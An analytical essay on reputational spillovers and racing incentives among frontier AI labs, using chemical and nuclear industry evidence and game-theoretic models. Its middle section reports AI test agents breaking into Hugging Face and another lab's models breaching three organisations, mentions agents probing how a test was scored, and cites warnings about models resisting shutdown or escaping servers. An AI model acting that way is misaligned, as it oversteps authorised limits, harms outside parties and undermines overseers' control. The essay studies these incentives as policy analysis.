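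Barnett and King followed the American chemical industry for much longer. Their sample contained 735 companies with chemical operations between 1980 and 2000. They searched newspapers for accidents, found 359 candidates and kept 92 that had injured or killed someone. They left out Bhopal because it was so extreme. For each accident, they measured the five-day cumulative abnormal returns of the other companies.

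An average accident, which injured three or four employees, cost the company responsible about 1.4 per cent of its share price. If an employee died, it lost a further 2.6 per cent. Other companies in the same branch of the industry lost 0.15 per cent after an average accident and another 0.83 per cent after a death.

Before Bhopal, an average accident cost these other companies about 0.3 per cent. Between Bhopal and the American launch of Responsible Care at the end of 1989, the average loss was about 1.1 per cent, and afterwards it was negligible.

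The middle period shows how little of the damage a careless company may bear. Imagine a company with ten rivals of its own size. If it loses 1.4 per cent of its value and each rival loses 1.1 per cent, the rivals together lose almost eight times as much as it does. It bears about a ninth of the total. (This is a rough guide, because the 1.4 per cent is an average for all 21 years.)

After 1989, accidents at companies in Responsible Care did less harm to the rest of the industry than before. This self-policing program may have reduced the harm without making plants safer. Barnett and King suggest that members had reassured the public through plant tours, openness about risks and quick, coordinated responses to accidents. Other researchers found that members cut their pollution no faster than non-members did.

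A shared reputation can also give companies a reason to hide problems. Trout recounts that the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, and the case began to expose damaging facts about both companies. Other nuclear plant owners pressed them to settle, and they abruptly did. Labs that worry about AI's overall reputation might likewise prefer that a rival's near miss stay private.

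Barnett and King's result is less certain than their sample of 30,751 observations suggests. Each observation pairs one company with one accident. Only about 4 per cent came from before Bhopal and 17 per cent from between Bhopal and Responsible Care, or roughly four and sixteen accidents respectively. Share prices in one industry also tend to move together, so an unrelated bad week could distort hundreds of observations at once. Barnett and King did test whether the public had forgotten Bhopal, and found no sign that the passage of time explained the decline.

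They also avoided claiming that losses of around 1 per cent had driven companies to create Responsible Care. They thought managers were worried about what a much larger accident would do.

### Why an AI catastrophe would be a collective loss

Trout applies the theory of shared reputation to frontier AI and separates everyday failures from catastrophes. Chatbot users can judge daily reliability fairly well, partly because researchers publish tests of how often each model invents facts. Businesses find it harder to foresee what an AI system will do across their operations. But insurers have begun to cover small and medium failures, and customers can judge a product's quality partly by whether insurers are willing to cover it. Trout is therefore reluctant to call for government intervention to address everyday failures.

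A catastrophe at one AI company would hurt the whole industry. Trout expects public and regulatory backlash, and in the extreme case a new "AI winter", a long period in which funding for the field and interest in it decline. The public might lose the benefits of AI for a generation while society found other ways to manage the risks. Because labs can free-ride on each other's caution, Trout expects them to take far less care than would be efficient.

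This prediction relies on analogies with aviation and nuclear power, since no AI accident on that scale has happened. The nuclear analogy is imperfect because the utilities' customers could not switch providers. If the public blamed one lab's methods rather than AI in general, much of the loss might fall on that lab alone. But a catastrophe involving an unfamiliar technology would probably hurt the rest of the industry too.

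Free-riding also depends on how the public judges an industry. If people judge AI by the average lab, a careless lab can benefit from its rivals' good conduct. *Weak links and the management of reputational interdependencies* argues that an industry's reputation increasingly depends on its worst member. In that case, a careless lab benefits less from its rivals' good conduct, but the most careful labs also gain little from being even more careful. They would gain more by helping or pressing the weakest lab to improve.

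Trout gives another reason labs may fear the shared loss too little. If governments consider AI vital to the economy or national security, they may rescue the industry after a disaster. A lab that expects a rescue has less to fear from its own accident and less reason to inspect anyone else's agents.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The attack took place between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. METR thought these agents were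 mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

OpenAI's revenue seems to have kept growing. Its annual rate was over $20 billion in 2025 (Sherwood News, *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*, 2026) and above $40 billion by 13 August 2026 (The Business Times, *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*, 2026). On 29 September, Axios reported a rate close to $70 billion, citing unnamed sources (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, 2026). That would be a rise of about 75 per cent in under seven weeks, so the last two reports may not have measured the same thing.

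Anthropic, a close rival, had revenue running at more than $65 billion a year by the end of July, according to Reuters in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). The figure comes from a single unnamed source and dates from less than two weeks after OpenAI identified its agents, too soon to show whether customers had switched.

Counts of each lab's users would be more direct evidence than revenue, which business contracts can keep steady for months after customers lose confidence. Broad surveys can't replace those counts. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, cites census data showing that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. Most of those months came before the breach, and the figure doesn't distinguish one lab's customers from another's.

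OpenAI's customers also had no obvious reason to leave. The breach harmed an outside company and happened during a test, not through a product customers were using. Trout argues that market forces discourage accidents like this less than they discourage faults in the product itself.

Investors don't seem to have lost confidence in OpenAI either. Its valuation was $852 billion in March, and by late September it was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (Reuters, citing Bloomberg, *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports*, 2026). The higher valuation is only what OpenAI was reportedly asking.

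Because OpenAI's shares did not trade on an exchange, nobody can repeat Barnett and King's measurement for the company at fault. Some of its rivals are listed, but they had other news that month. *Alphabet's stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) linked a fall in Alphabet's shares to higher spending. Barnett and King dropped fifteen accidents from their sample because of other company news.

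Any effect on public opinion is also hard to isolate. Trout cited a Pew survey from April 2025 as evidence that the American public was already pessimistic about AI, so negative poll results after the breach would not by themselves show that it had changed people's minds. A better test would be to ask people the same questions about named labs before and after a breach. Such comparisons can reveal large effects. According to Yue and Ingram, a market research index of the whole energy industry's reputation fell by 25 per cent after BP's oil spill in 2010.

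Officials singled out OpenAI to some extent. Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026) that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into the company. OpenAI also lost time by pausing some of its training. Action that affected its rivals is harder to trace to the breach. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating several labs, but Axios noted in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) that the investigation had started before OpenAI disclosed the incident. On 29 September, OpenAI and five other companies signed an accord at the White House on internal controls and outside auditors, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, so it is at most a mild collective punishment.

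This does not show that labs are safe from each other's accidents. Nobody died in the breach, and Barnett and King excluded chemical accidents without injuries or deaths because these were too minor to move even the responsible company's share price. Their rules would have excluded an incident like this one.

Rapid growth would also hide a moderate loss. If OpenAI's revenue doubled between the end of 2025 and mid-August 2026, it grew by roughly 10 per cent a month. At that rate, the company would make up a 1 per cent loss of revenue in about three days. It also began releasing a new flagship model on 3 September (AFP, *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra*, 2026), which may have attracted customers whom the breach would otherwise have put off.

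The effect of OpenAI's accident on its rivals is also hard to isolate. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). If customers or officials became more suspicious of Anthropic that summer, they may have been reacting to Anthropic's conduct rather than OpenAI's.

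The reaction to a later accident could also be much stronger. In the chemical industry, an average accident cost other companies nearly four times as much in the years after Bhopal as before. An investor who looked only at the early 1980s would have seen little shared damage and might have concluded that chemical companies did not need to police each other.

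## What an AI lab gains by deploying first

Some of the customers, investors and researchers that a lab wins by deploying first would otherwise have gone to a rival. Others are new to the industry, such as a hospital that had never used an agent before. If every lab waited two months before deploying an agent it had doubts about, none would lose business to the others in that time, and together they would lose only two months of new business. The labs would therefore lose less from a joint delay if most of what they gain by going first comes from rivals.

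### Customers

OpenAI and Anthropic compete more directly for businesses than for the general public. In late 2025 OpenAI had about 800 million monthly users and Anthropic 20 million, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s*. Their large institutional customers were much more similar. OpenAI's included the drug company Moderna, the consulting firm PwC and the bank Morgan Stanley, and Anthropic's included Pfizer, Boston Consulting Group and the investment firm Bridgewater. Salesforce was a customer of OpenAI and an investor in Anthropic.

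OpenAI led early among business customers but lost that lead. Its share of business use fell from 50 per cent in 2023 to 25 per cent in late 2025, when Anthropic had 32 per cent and Google 20, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic lays the groundwork for $300Bn IPO* (2025). The article linked the reversal to two Anthropic models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7, which attracted programmers and companies with strict compliance rules. It did not say who measured the shares, so they are only a rough guide.

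A company can lose market share without losing customers. If the market grew fourfold while OpenAI's share halved, OpenAI's sales to businesses doubled. New customers may have chosen Anthropic, and existing OpenAI customers may have added Claude while keeping ChatGPT.

Revenue figures suggest that much of Anthropic's growth was new revenue for the industry rather than revenue taken from OpenAI. Trout cites a report that Anthropic's revenue was running at $1.4 billion a year in March 2025, shortly after the release of Claude 3.7. By that December the company was projecting a rate of about $26 billion for 2026, and according to Reuters' source, it had far exceeded that rate by the end of July. OpenAI's revenue was also rising fast, though it might have risen faster without Claude as a rival.

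The revenue from a single release is harder to estimate. OpenAI's revenue reportedly jumped in September 2026, less than four weeks after the first release of GPT-6 Astra, but the figures are too uncertain to credit the growth to one model.

Companies can also pay several labs at once. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, point out that one model may be better at mathematics and another at writing code, so a customer may willingly pay for both indefinitely. They also doubt that AI labs benefit from early customers the way social networks do, where each new member makes the service more useful to the rest. Labs now improve their models mainly by having them practise on hard problems with checkable answers, and user data contributes little.

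If Goldstein and Salib are right, an early lead in customers does not help a lab win more of them. But they infer this from the structure of the market, without measuring how many companies use several labs or how often companies switch. A company that already pays two labs can move work between them quickly, while one that has built its software around a single agent would first have to rewrite and retest it.

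### How long a lead lasts

The lead in capability now changes hands often. The research organisation Epoch AI, in *The Epoch Brief* (2026), reported how long each model had topped its index, which combines many tests of what models can do. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and by June 2026 the lead had changed hands 17 times, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The median model stayed on top for about seven weeks. (A lab can replace its own leading model, so some labs may have led for longer than any one of their models did.)

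Suppose a lab holds back its best agent for eight weeks to investigate a fault. Because leads are short, a rival will probably have released something better by then, and the lab may never take the lead with that agent. But a short lead is also worth less. The lab would soon have lost it anyway, and it can try to regain it with its next model.

How much a lab loses by missing a period in the lead depends on how long customers stay. If each customer won during that period brought in $10,000 a week, one who left when a better model appeared seven weeks later would be worth at most $70,000, while one who stayed for three years would be worth about $1.6 million. The lab's loss would therefore be over twenty times as large if customers stayed for three years.

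OpenAI's history suggests that a lead is worth less than labs may fear. GPT-4 stayed ahead of its rivals for longer than any model since, yet OpenAI's share of business use halved. Goldstein and Salib give the earlier example of Google, which in 2017 invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Google had more money and computing power than any start-up, but OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it.

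Even so, after Google released Gemini 3 in late 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red". Asianet Newsable reports that the company paused work on advertising, shopping tools and health agents so that staff could make ChatGPT faster, more reliable and more personal. OpenAI put off projects that might have earned it money because it was worried about falling behind.

Falling behind can be expensive even if being first is not especially profitable. A lab may lose few customers if it releases its agent a month after its rivals, but it could lose many if its models are worse for a year. If so, labs should worry less about a short pause than an open-ended one, particularly if their rivals pause too.

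Labs also face cheaper imitators. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Goldstein and Salib note that GPT-4 cost over $100 million to train, while in 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a much better model for just over $5 million, not counting the research behind it. Anyone could copy DeepSeek's model for free. A leading lab can therefore charge a high price only for abilities that free models don't yet have, and Goldstein and Salib expect each of these opportunities to be short.

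If a lab has seven months before imitators catch up, delaying release by two months uses up more than a quarter of that time. This assumes that the imitators advance at the same speed whatever the lab does. Some of them may use distillation, in which one model is trained on another's outputs. They can't distill an agent until people outside the lab can use it, so delaying its release would delay them too. The lab would then earn its revenue later but lose less of it than if the imitators had kept their pace.

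### Investors

Investors pay mainly for a lab's expected growth. Trout calculated that in early 2025 OpenAI was valued at about 75 times its latest annual revenue, Anthropic at about 30 times and xAI at about 800 times. At such valuations, a small change in expectations can matter more to a lab's owners than the sales from any one product.

Anthropic's planned share listing gives an idea of the sums involved. Investors valued the company at $965 billion in May 2026. The Straits Times' *Anthropic opens books on AI’s explosive growth and staggering costs* reports that some valued it at about $1.5 trillion when it published its prospectus on 26 October, down from roughly $2 trillion a week earlier. The $500 billion fall was about thirty times Anthropic's revenue for the first half of the year. It came after Anthropic disclosed some of its finances, but share prices were also falling around the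 world.

Labs need investors because they spend so much. OpenAI has forecast an operating loss of $74 billion for 2028, about three-quarters of its projected revenue. Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, but most of this came from a rise in the value of bonds that investors can convert into its shares, so the company used far less cash than that.

OpenAI and Anthropic may be competing for some of the same investors' money. In December 2025, when both seemed likely to go public in 2026, Asianet Newsable suggested that high share prices might force investors to choose one of them. But large backers can own part of both. Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, and Nvidia, another OpenAI investor, also agreed to invest in Anthropic. Such an investor would have a reason to want the two labs to police each other, because it gains little when a customer moves from one to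 the other and could lose on both investments if an accident turned the public against AI agents.

Trout thinks start-ups fear falling behind more than a rare disaster, and draws on a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric. In the model, a company can fail because it earns too little or because it owes too much after an accident. If low earnings are the greater danger, the company spends too little on precautions.

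A hypothetical start-up has a 30 per cent chance of running out of money if it delays an agent by three months, and a 20 per cent chance if it releases the agent now. Releasing it now also raises the chance of a ruinous accident tenfold, from 0.1 per cent to 1 per cent. The start-up is still more likely to survive if it releases now, because its total chance of failing is about 21 per cent, compared with 30 per cent if it delays.

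Trout cites some evidence of this effect in other industries. Studies, including one of airlines, found that companies with low profit margins had less safe products or more workplace injuries. Goldstein and Salib describe a possible future in which competition cuts AI labs' profits to about 1 per cent of revenue. A lab would then gain less profit from each extra sale, but it would also have less money to fall back on during a long safety investigation.

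Fear of failure explains the behaviour of small labs better than that of the largest. In 2025, Trout put Anthropic's revenue at about $2 billion a year. A company with many times that revenue is less likely to collapse because of a two-month delay. Google and Meta can also fund their AI work with profits from other businesses.

A share listing can make a lab more cautious too. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its models might try to "resist shutdown" or conceal information, so if they later did, it could face awkward questions about what it had done to prevent it. According to the French technology site Clubic, OpenAI postponed its own listing until 2027, and Altman linked the delay to safety concerns. If that was the real reason, OpenAI put safety ahead of early access to the stock market. But John Bergmayer, a lawyer at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, told Clubic that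 companies are sometimes cautious because they doubt the markets will support a listing.

### Researchers

Meta's hiring in 2025 shows how much a company will pay to catch up. Its Llama 4 model had disappointed, and The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’* quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, as admitting that the company had been "off the trajectory that we needed to be on". He set up a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and spent billions on hiring, according to the newsletter Sources. One recruit was Alexandr Wang, who had run Scale AI, a supplier of training data.

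The money did not quickly put Meta back among the leaders. In August 2026, Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* reported that Meta's recent models still fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and that the company wanted to reassure investors that it could compete. Meta is profitable and was in no danger of failing, so labs evidently dislike being behind even when they don't risk bankruptcy.

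Deploying first helps a lab attract researchers, and this is the gain that labs most clearly take from each other. A lab can find customers who have never used AI, but most people who know how to train a frontier model already work at a frontier lab, so hiring them usually means taking them from a competitor. Researchers who change employers may also bring unwritten knowledge with them, even if they reveal no secrets.

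Employees can easily change companies, especially in California, where the law does not let employers stop staff from joining a competitor. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Altman returned within days. Trout treats the threat as evidence that employees of these companies can take much of the companies' value with them when they leave.

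It is less clear that researchers choose whichever lab releases first. They may want to work on the best models, but pay, colleagues and computing power also matter. Meta's spending suggests that a lagging lab has to offer more money, though Meta may have had to pay so much because it was hiring many people at once. Comparing researchers' moves between labs before and after major releases would provide better evidence than one company's hiring costs.

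### Employees who want a slower pace

A reckless lab can also face opposition from its own staff. In late July 2026, soon after the breach of Hugging Face, more than 1,200 employees of frontier labs signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) lists it among several rival statements about AI policy that appeared within a few days. According to Il Foglio's *The new divide in the American AI sector* (2026), the signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. They wanted to "buy time to address emerging risks", as quoted in Semafor's *OpenAI, Anthropic back calls for US to pace tech development*.

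OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the letter, so signing it probably carried little risk for their staff. Its request was also addressed to the government, so an employee could sign and still want their own lab to keep up with its rivals until everyone slowed down. Roger Alford, a law professor and former antitrust official, told Clubic that the companies likewise don't want to disarm alone while their rivals go at full speed.

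The letter is nevertheless useful evidence about what researchers want. If many of them would accept a slower pace, a lab that joined a shared pause might not lose its best people to boredom or ambition, and might even find it easier to recruit. A lab that refused to join could face complaints from its own staff, who would know more than outsiders about which agents were doubtful.

Resignations hurt a lab more directly. Hindustan Times' *Zuckerberg rejects calls to slow AI boom* links to reports about two Anthropic employees who left with warnings about human survival. If twenty senior researchers quit because their lab released a questionable agent, the lab would lose part of what it had gained by deploying first.

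But these two people left a company whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, was himself calling for a slower pace. Their warnings seem to have been about where AI as a whole is heading, and a lab can't prevent that kind of resignation by holding back one agent. Departures can also make a lab less cautious if the most worried people leave. Staff would have more influence if hundreds of them threatened to leave over a specific release. OpenAI's staff showed in 2023 that they can organise on that scale, though they did it to bring back a chief executive.

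### When competition rewards safety

Zuckerberg argues that competition makes labs careful. On 15 September 2026 he wrote that people "won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them", meaning agents that don't do what their users intend. He expects labs that neglect this problem to fall behind. He also expects trust to soon distinguish good AI products from bad ones, and he sees the risk of lawsuits as another reason for companies to be careful. He concluded that each lab can slow down when safety requires it, without an industry-wide agreement (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*).

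Mark Zuckerberg gave the example of Meta, which delayed its Muse model, which includes personalised agents, for several months to work on safety and security without asking its rivals to do the same. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, similarly said that companies should not release products they are not confident are safe, and that market pressure would hold them to account, as ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports. Their argument isn't wrong just because both men run companies that would lose business in a general slowdown.

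The argument is strongest for faults that buyers can see. A company will soon lose a customer if its agent deletes the customer's files or ignores instructions. Economic research that Trout reviews finds that companies selling very similar products may even spend more on safety than is efficient, because each hopes to win the others' customers. OpenAI's "code red" partly fits this pattern because one of its aims was to make ChatGPT more reliable. Anthropic's success with companies that have strict compliance rules may also fit, although many customers probably came for Claude's programming skills.

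Muse is weaker evidence than Zuckerberg suggests. Meta was behind OpenAI and Anthropic, so it had no lead to lose by waiting. It also had good reason to fear how its own users would react if a personal agent misbehaved and harmed them.

Customers have much less reason to punish an agent for harming someone else. In 2025, Trout distinguished accidents that hurt a company's customers from those that hurt outsiders. He illustrated the first kind with a coding agent that introduces a bug into a customer's software and causes widespread shutdowns, and the second with a model that escapes to other servers during a test and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. The Hugging Face breach, about seven months later, resembled the second example.

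Rare faults are also hard for any one buyer to notice from its own experience, even when the total harm is large. Suppose a company gives an agent 1,000 tasks a month. If the agent fails badly once in 100 tasks, the company will see about ten failures in the first month. If the agent attacks a stranger's computer once in 10 million tasks, the company can expect to see one such attack in about 830 years. But if 100,000 companies use the agent this much, there will be about ten such attacks every month.

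Buyers might learn about such attacks from the news and would then have to decide whether to give up a useful agent because it endangered other people. Some would, particularly if their own customers complained or they feared being sued. Others might think their own tasks were very unlikely to cause trouble. A lab that had spent months removing the fault could find it hard to charge them more for the safer version.

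Trout looked to a survey of machine-learning experts for signs that labs neglect the risk of rare catastrophes. Seventy per cent of the experts said safety research should have more or much more priority. When the question gave biased decisions as one example of a safety problem, fewer chose "much more". Trout infers that the experts were especially worried about neglect of catastrophic risks. This is weak evidence, because it depends on how a question was worded and on the experts' opinions of how labs set priorities.

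The threat of lawsuits, which Zuckerberg also mentions, could protect outsiders better than customers' choices do. But a company can't pay more than it has. Trout thought in 2025 that a sudden liability of $20 billion could bankrupt many AI start-ups. A company that investors value at $1.5 trillion could probably raise that much, unless the accident that caused the liability had also destroyed their confidence. Liability may therefore deter the largest labs more than it did a year earlier, but this protection comes from the courts and would exist even if the labs did not compete.

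Customers have the least influence over agents that a lab uses only in its own research. Zuckerberg wants labs to devote most of their computing power to products for people, and less to "racing towards recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help build better AI systems. He says Meta has committed to this. If other labs did the same, more of their agents would have to satisfy customers. But a lab that automated its research could produce better products sooner, so competition for customers gives each lab a reason to break such a commitment.

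## When the shared loss outweighs the gain from going first

A lab can stand to lose a great deal from an accident and still profit by risking one. A simple model helps show when. Suppose each of N labs could deploy an agent that may be unsafe. A lab that deploys gains G, of which g is new value for the industry and the rest is business taken from rivals. With probability p, the agent causes an accident. The lab responsible then loses D through lawsuits and lost customers, and every lab, including that one, loses a further R because the accident damages their shared reputation.

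A lab that cares only about its own profit will withhold the agent unprompted if its expected loss exceeds its gain:

p(D + R) > G

The labs as a group are better off if it withholds the agent whenever

p(D + NR) > g

The conditions differ because the lab ignores both the damage to its rivals and the business they lose to it.

### A worked example

Suppose there are five labs, and the agent has a 2 per cent chance of causing an accident. The accident would cost every lab $20 billion and the lab responsible a further $10 billion. Deploying first is worth $3 billion, of which $0.5 billion is new value. These numbers are illustrative, since neither share prices after past accidents nor the labs' revenues are enough to determine R or G for a frontier lab.

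The lab's expected loss is 2 per cent of $30 billion, or $0.6 billion. It deploys, because it expects to end up $2.4 billion ahead. The industry's expected loss is 2 per cent of $110 billion, or $2.2 billion, and it gets only $0.5 billion of new value in return. The other four labs together lose $2.5 billion of business and another $1.6 billion in expected damage.

The rivals therefore have a strong but suspect motive to police the lab. They would lose the $2.5 billion even if the agent were perfectly safe, so competitors running a policing body would be tempted to question the safety of any successful product.

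With these figures, a lab holds back on its own only if the chance of an accident is above 10 per cent, but the labs as a group would prefer that everyone hold back above about 0.45 per cent. Between those two levels, each lab deploys agents that the labs together would rather keep off the market.

Changing one assumption at a time helps to separate the effect of competition from the effect of free-riding (amounts in billions of dollars):

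| Who decides | Gain from deploying | Expected loss it counts | Deploys? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab in the example | 3.0 | 0.6 | Yes |
| Lab that takes no business from rivals | 0.5 | 0.6 | No |
| Lab that pays for all the damage to the industry | 3.0 | 2.2 | Yes |
| Utility with a territorial monopoly | 0.1 | 0.6 | No |

Competition for customers causes more of the harm here than free-riding does. If the lab could not take business from rivals, it would hold back even without an industry body. If it had to pay for everyone's losses but could still take rivals' customers, it would deploy. The result in the second row is close, though. At a 1 per cent risk, a lab that took no business from rivals would expect to lose $0.3 billion and would also deploy.

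The utility in the last row saves $0.1 billion by skipping a precaution and faces the same risk and damage as the lab, so its expected loss far exceeds the saving and it takes the precaution. But the chance that one skipped precaution causes a meltdown is surely far below 2 per cent. With these figures, the utility would skip the precaution at any risk below 0.33 per cent, while the utilities as a group would want it taken at any risk above 0.09 per cent. Between those two levels a utility free-rides too, so even monopolies needed a body like INPO.

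The comparison also helps address the gap in the argument from competition. The lab gains thirty times as much as the utility, but the utility's loss from an accident exceeded its gain by so much that a loss five times as large, or $150 billion, would be enough to make the lab hold back. A loss of that size is conceivable for the largest labs, since Anthropic's valuation fell by more than that in one week of October 2026. A start-up worth $20 billion can't lose that much, so this kind of caution would have to come from the biggest companies.

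### When rivals deploy anyway

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, summarises a common defence of racing as the claim that if we don't build the dangerous system, someone else will. We can use the model to check how far this excuses racing.

Suppose k rivals have already deployed, each agent has its own independent chance p of causing an accident, and the shared loss strikes only once, however many accidents there are. A further agent then matters to the shared loss only if all the others behave, which has probability (1 − p)^k. One more deployer therefore adds

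p(1 − p)^k

to the chance of the shared loss. With a risk of 2 per cent and four rivals, this is 1.8 per cent, almost as much as if nobody else had deployed. The excuse is worthless at that level of risk. With a risk of 30 per cent per agent, however, one more deployer adds only 7 per cent rather than 30, because the rivals will probably cause a disaster anyway. So the excuse is best when the agents are most dangerous.

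At some levels of risk, the lab's decision depends entirely on what it expects its rivals to do. If the risk is 12 per cent and the gain from deploying is still $3 billion, deploying while the others withhold adds $3.6 billion of expected losses, so the lab withholds too. If all four deploy, its own agent adds only $2.6 billion, so it deploys. Universal withholding and universal deployment are therefore both stable. This makes the labs' situation a coordination problem, unlike the prisoner's dilemma at 2 per cent, where each does better by deploying whatever the others do. Credible information about one another's plans could be enough to solve the coordination problem.

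*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds a similar divide. In its model, two firms advance a technology, a firm that stops cannot restart, and progress at the frontier may end both firms' profits. When the risk is low compared with the profit from advancing, a firm continues whatever its rival does. When the risk is high, it wants to stop if and only if its rival does. If each firm sees at once that the other has stopped, neither goes beyond a definite point, though they may go further than a monopolist would. If firms learn slowly enough that their rival has stopped, racing until disaster can become self-sustaining.

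Faster detection does not always help, according to Fudenberg and Koh. If a firm is only moderately sure that its rival is rational, quick detection can tempt it to wait for the rival to stop first. If both firms wait, neither stops. Stopping first becomes safe again only when detection is even faster.

The calculation changes if all the agents share the same flaw, which is plausible because labs train their models in similar ways. In the extreme case, one set of circumstances triggers the flaw in every agent at once. The chance of the shared loss is then p whether one lab deploys or five do. By deploying, a lab that joins four others adds only the chance of its own D, so in the example it deploys at any risk below 30 per cent.

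A shared flaw makes the industry safer in one respect, because it lowers the chance of at least one accident. With five agents that each have a 30 per cent chance of an accident, that chance is 83 per cent if the risks are independent and 30 per cent if the flaw is shared. But once one rival has deployed, no lab can reduce that 30 per cent by holding back alone, so all of them have to hold back together.

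### Penalties and repeated encounters

An industry body could change the lab's decision with a sanction. If it imposes a penalty S and catches violations with probability q, the lab deploys only if its gain exceeds its expected losses plus qS. To deter the lab in the example, qS must be more than $2.4 billion. A body that caught half of all violations would need a penalty of over $4.8 billion, and one that caught a tenth would need over $24 billion. Raising the detection rate therefore deters the lab as much as raising the penalty by the same proportion. A body with authority to order the lab to withdraw its agent could also remove much of the $3 billion gain without a fine.

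Labs face this decision repeatedly, so they can also punish each other by ending their own restraint. Let b be what a lab earns in a round when it alone deploys, c what it earns when every lab holds back, and d what it earns in each round after restraint has collapsed. The discount factor is how much a lab values a dollar in the next round compared with a dollar now. If one breach leads everyone to deploy from then on, the lab that broke ranks earns b once and d in every later round. It does at least as well by holding back if

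discount factor ≥ (b − c) / (b − d)

In the example, b is $2.4 billion and c is zero. If all five labs deploy, the customers they take from each other cancel out, and each keeps its $0.5 billion of new value. Each also expects to lose $0.2 billion from its own accidents and faces a 9.6 per cent chance of the $20 billion shared loss. That makes d about −$1.6 billion, so the discount factor must be at least 0.6.

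Suppose the rounds are a year apart. A lab that discounts the future at 10 per cent a year has a discount factor of about 0.91 and would hold back without any outside penalty. A start-up with the same discount rate and a 30 per cent chance of failing before the next round has a discount factor of 0.64, which is barely high enough for it to hold back. The threat behind this restraint is credible, because once the others are deploying, each lab's best response is to deploy too.

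This result depends on rivals noticing the breach by the next round. If they take two rounds, the lab profits twice before they respond, and the required discount factor rises to 0.77. Labs can use agents internally for months before announcing them, so rivals may well notice a breach late.

The possibility of a decisive lead is a bigger problem. Suppose that breaking ranks also brings a 20 per cent chance of a lead that nobody can close, worth $100 billion. The payoff from breaking ranks rises to $22.4 billion, and the chance that rivals can retaliate is only 80 per cent. If everything else stays the same, a lab now needs a discount factor of at least about 0.95 to hold back, so the lab with a factor of 0.91 breaks ranks.

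*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* makes the same point in words. If AI progress is very rapid, developing AI responsibly becomes more like a game played once, and developers have less reason to cooperate. But the paper calls the argument that AI development is a race with a definite endpoint speculative, and notes that it may be a perpetual race to stay ahead. Labs have held only short leads in recent years, which fits a perpetual race better, though leads could lengthen if one lab automated its research before the others.

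The same paper identifies five factors that make cooperation more likely. Two are a high shared loss if everybody defects and a small gain from defecting while others cooperate, which correspond to a large R and a small G in the example. A third is a large shared gain from cooperation, which is the difference between c and d. A fourth is low exposure, meaning that a lab loses little if it holds back and its rivals don't. Exposure is high in the example, because a lab that waits while the other four deploy loses $2.5 billion of business to them. The lab could limit that loss by reserving the right to deploy as soon as anyone else does.

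Trust, the remaining factor, has less effect than one might expect. In a single round at 2 per cent risk, a lab certain that its rivals will hold back still gains $2.4 billion by deploying. Trust helps when the risk is high enough to create a coordination problem, or when the labs expect to face the same choice many times.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study the repeated case in more detail. Two firms choose how fast to advance their technology, while safety research progresses at a steady speed, slower than the firms are able to go. The firms are in danger whenever their technology is ahead of safety research, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. "Pacing" means advancing only as fast as safety research does. A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own technology improves and shrinks at rate β as its rival's does, so if both advance together, each firm's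 profit grows at α − β.

If v is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed, then two levels of risk matter:

(1 − v)(α − β) and (1 − v)α

Below the lower level, the firms can't sustain pacing. Between the two levels, both pacing and racing are stable. Above the upper level, pacing is still stable but unconditional racing isn't. With α = 2, β = 1 and safety research at half speed, the levels are 0.5 and 1. The lower level depends on what the firms gain by advancing together, much like g in the simpler model, and the upper level depends on what a firm gains for itself, like G. The business a firm takes from rivals therefore keeps racing stable in the middle range without ruling out restraint.

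One of their examples falls in that range, with a risk of 0.9. A firm with a small lead slows down to let its rival catch up, hoping for joint restraint, but the rival keeps racing. The leader's payoff is 0.3396, about 1.5 per cent less than the 0.3448 it would have received by racing from the start. That small loss is enough to deter a firm that expects no response.

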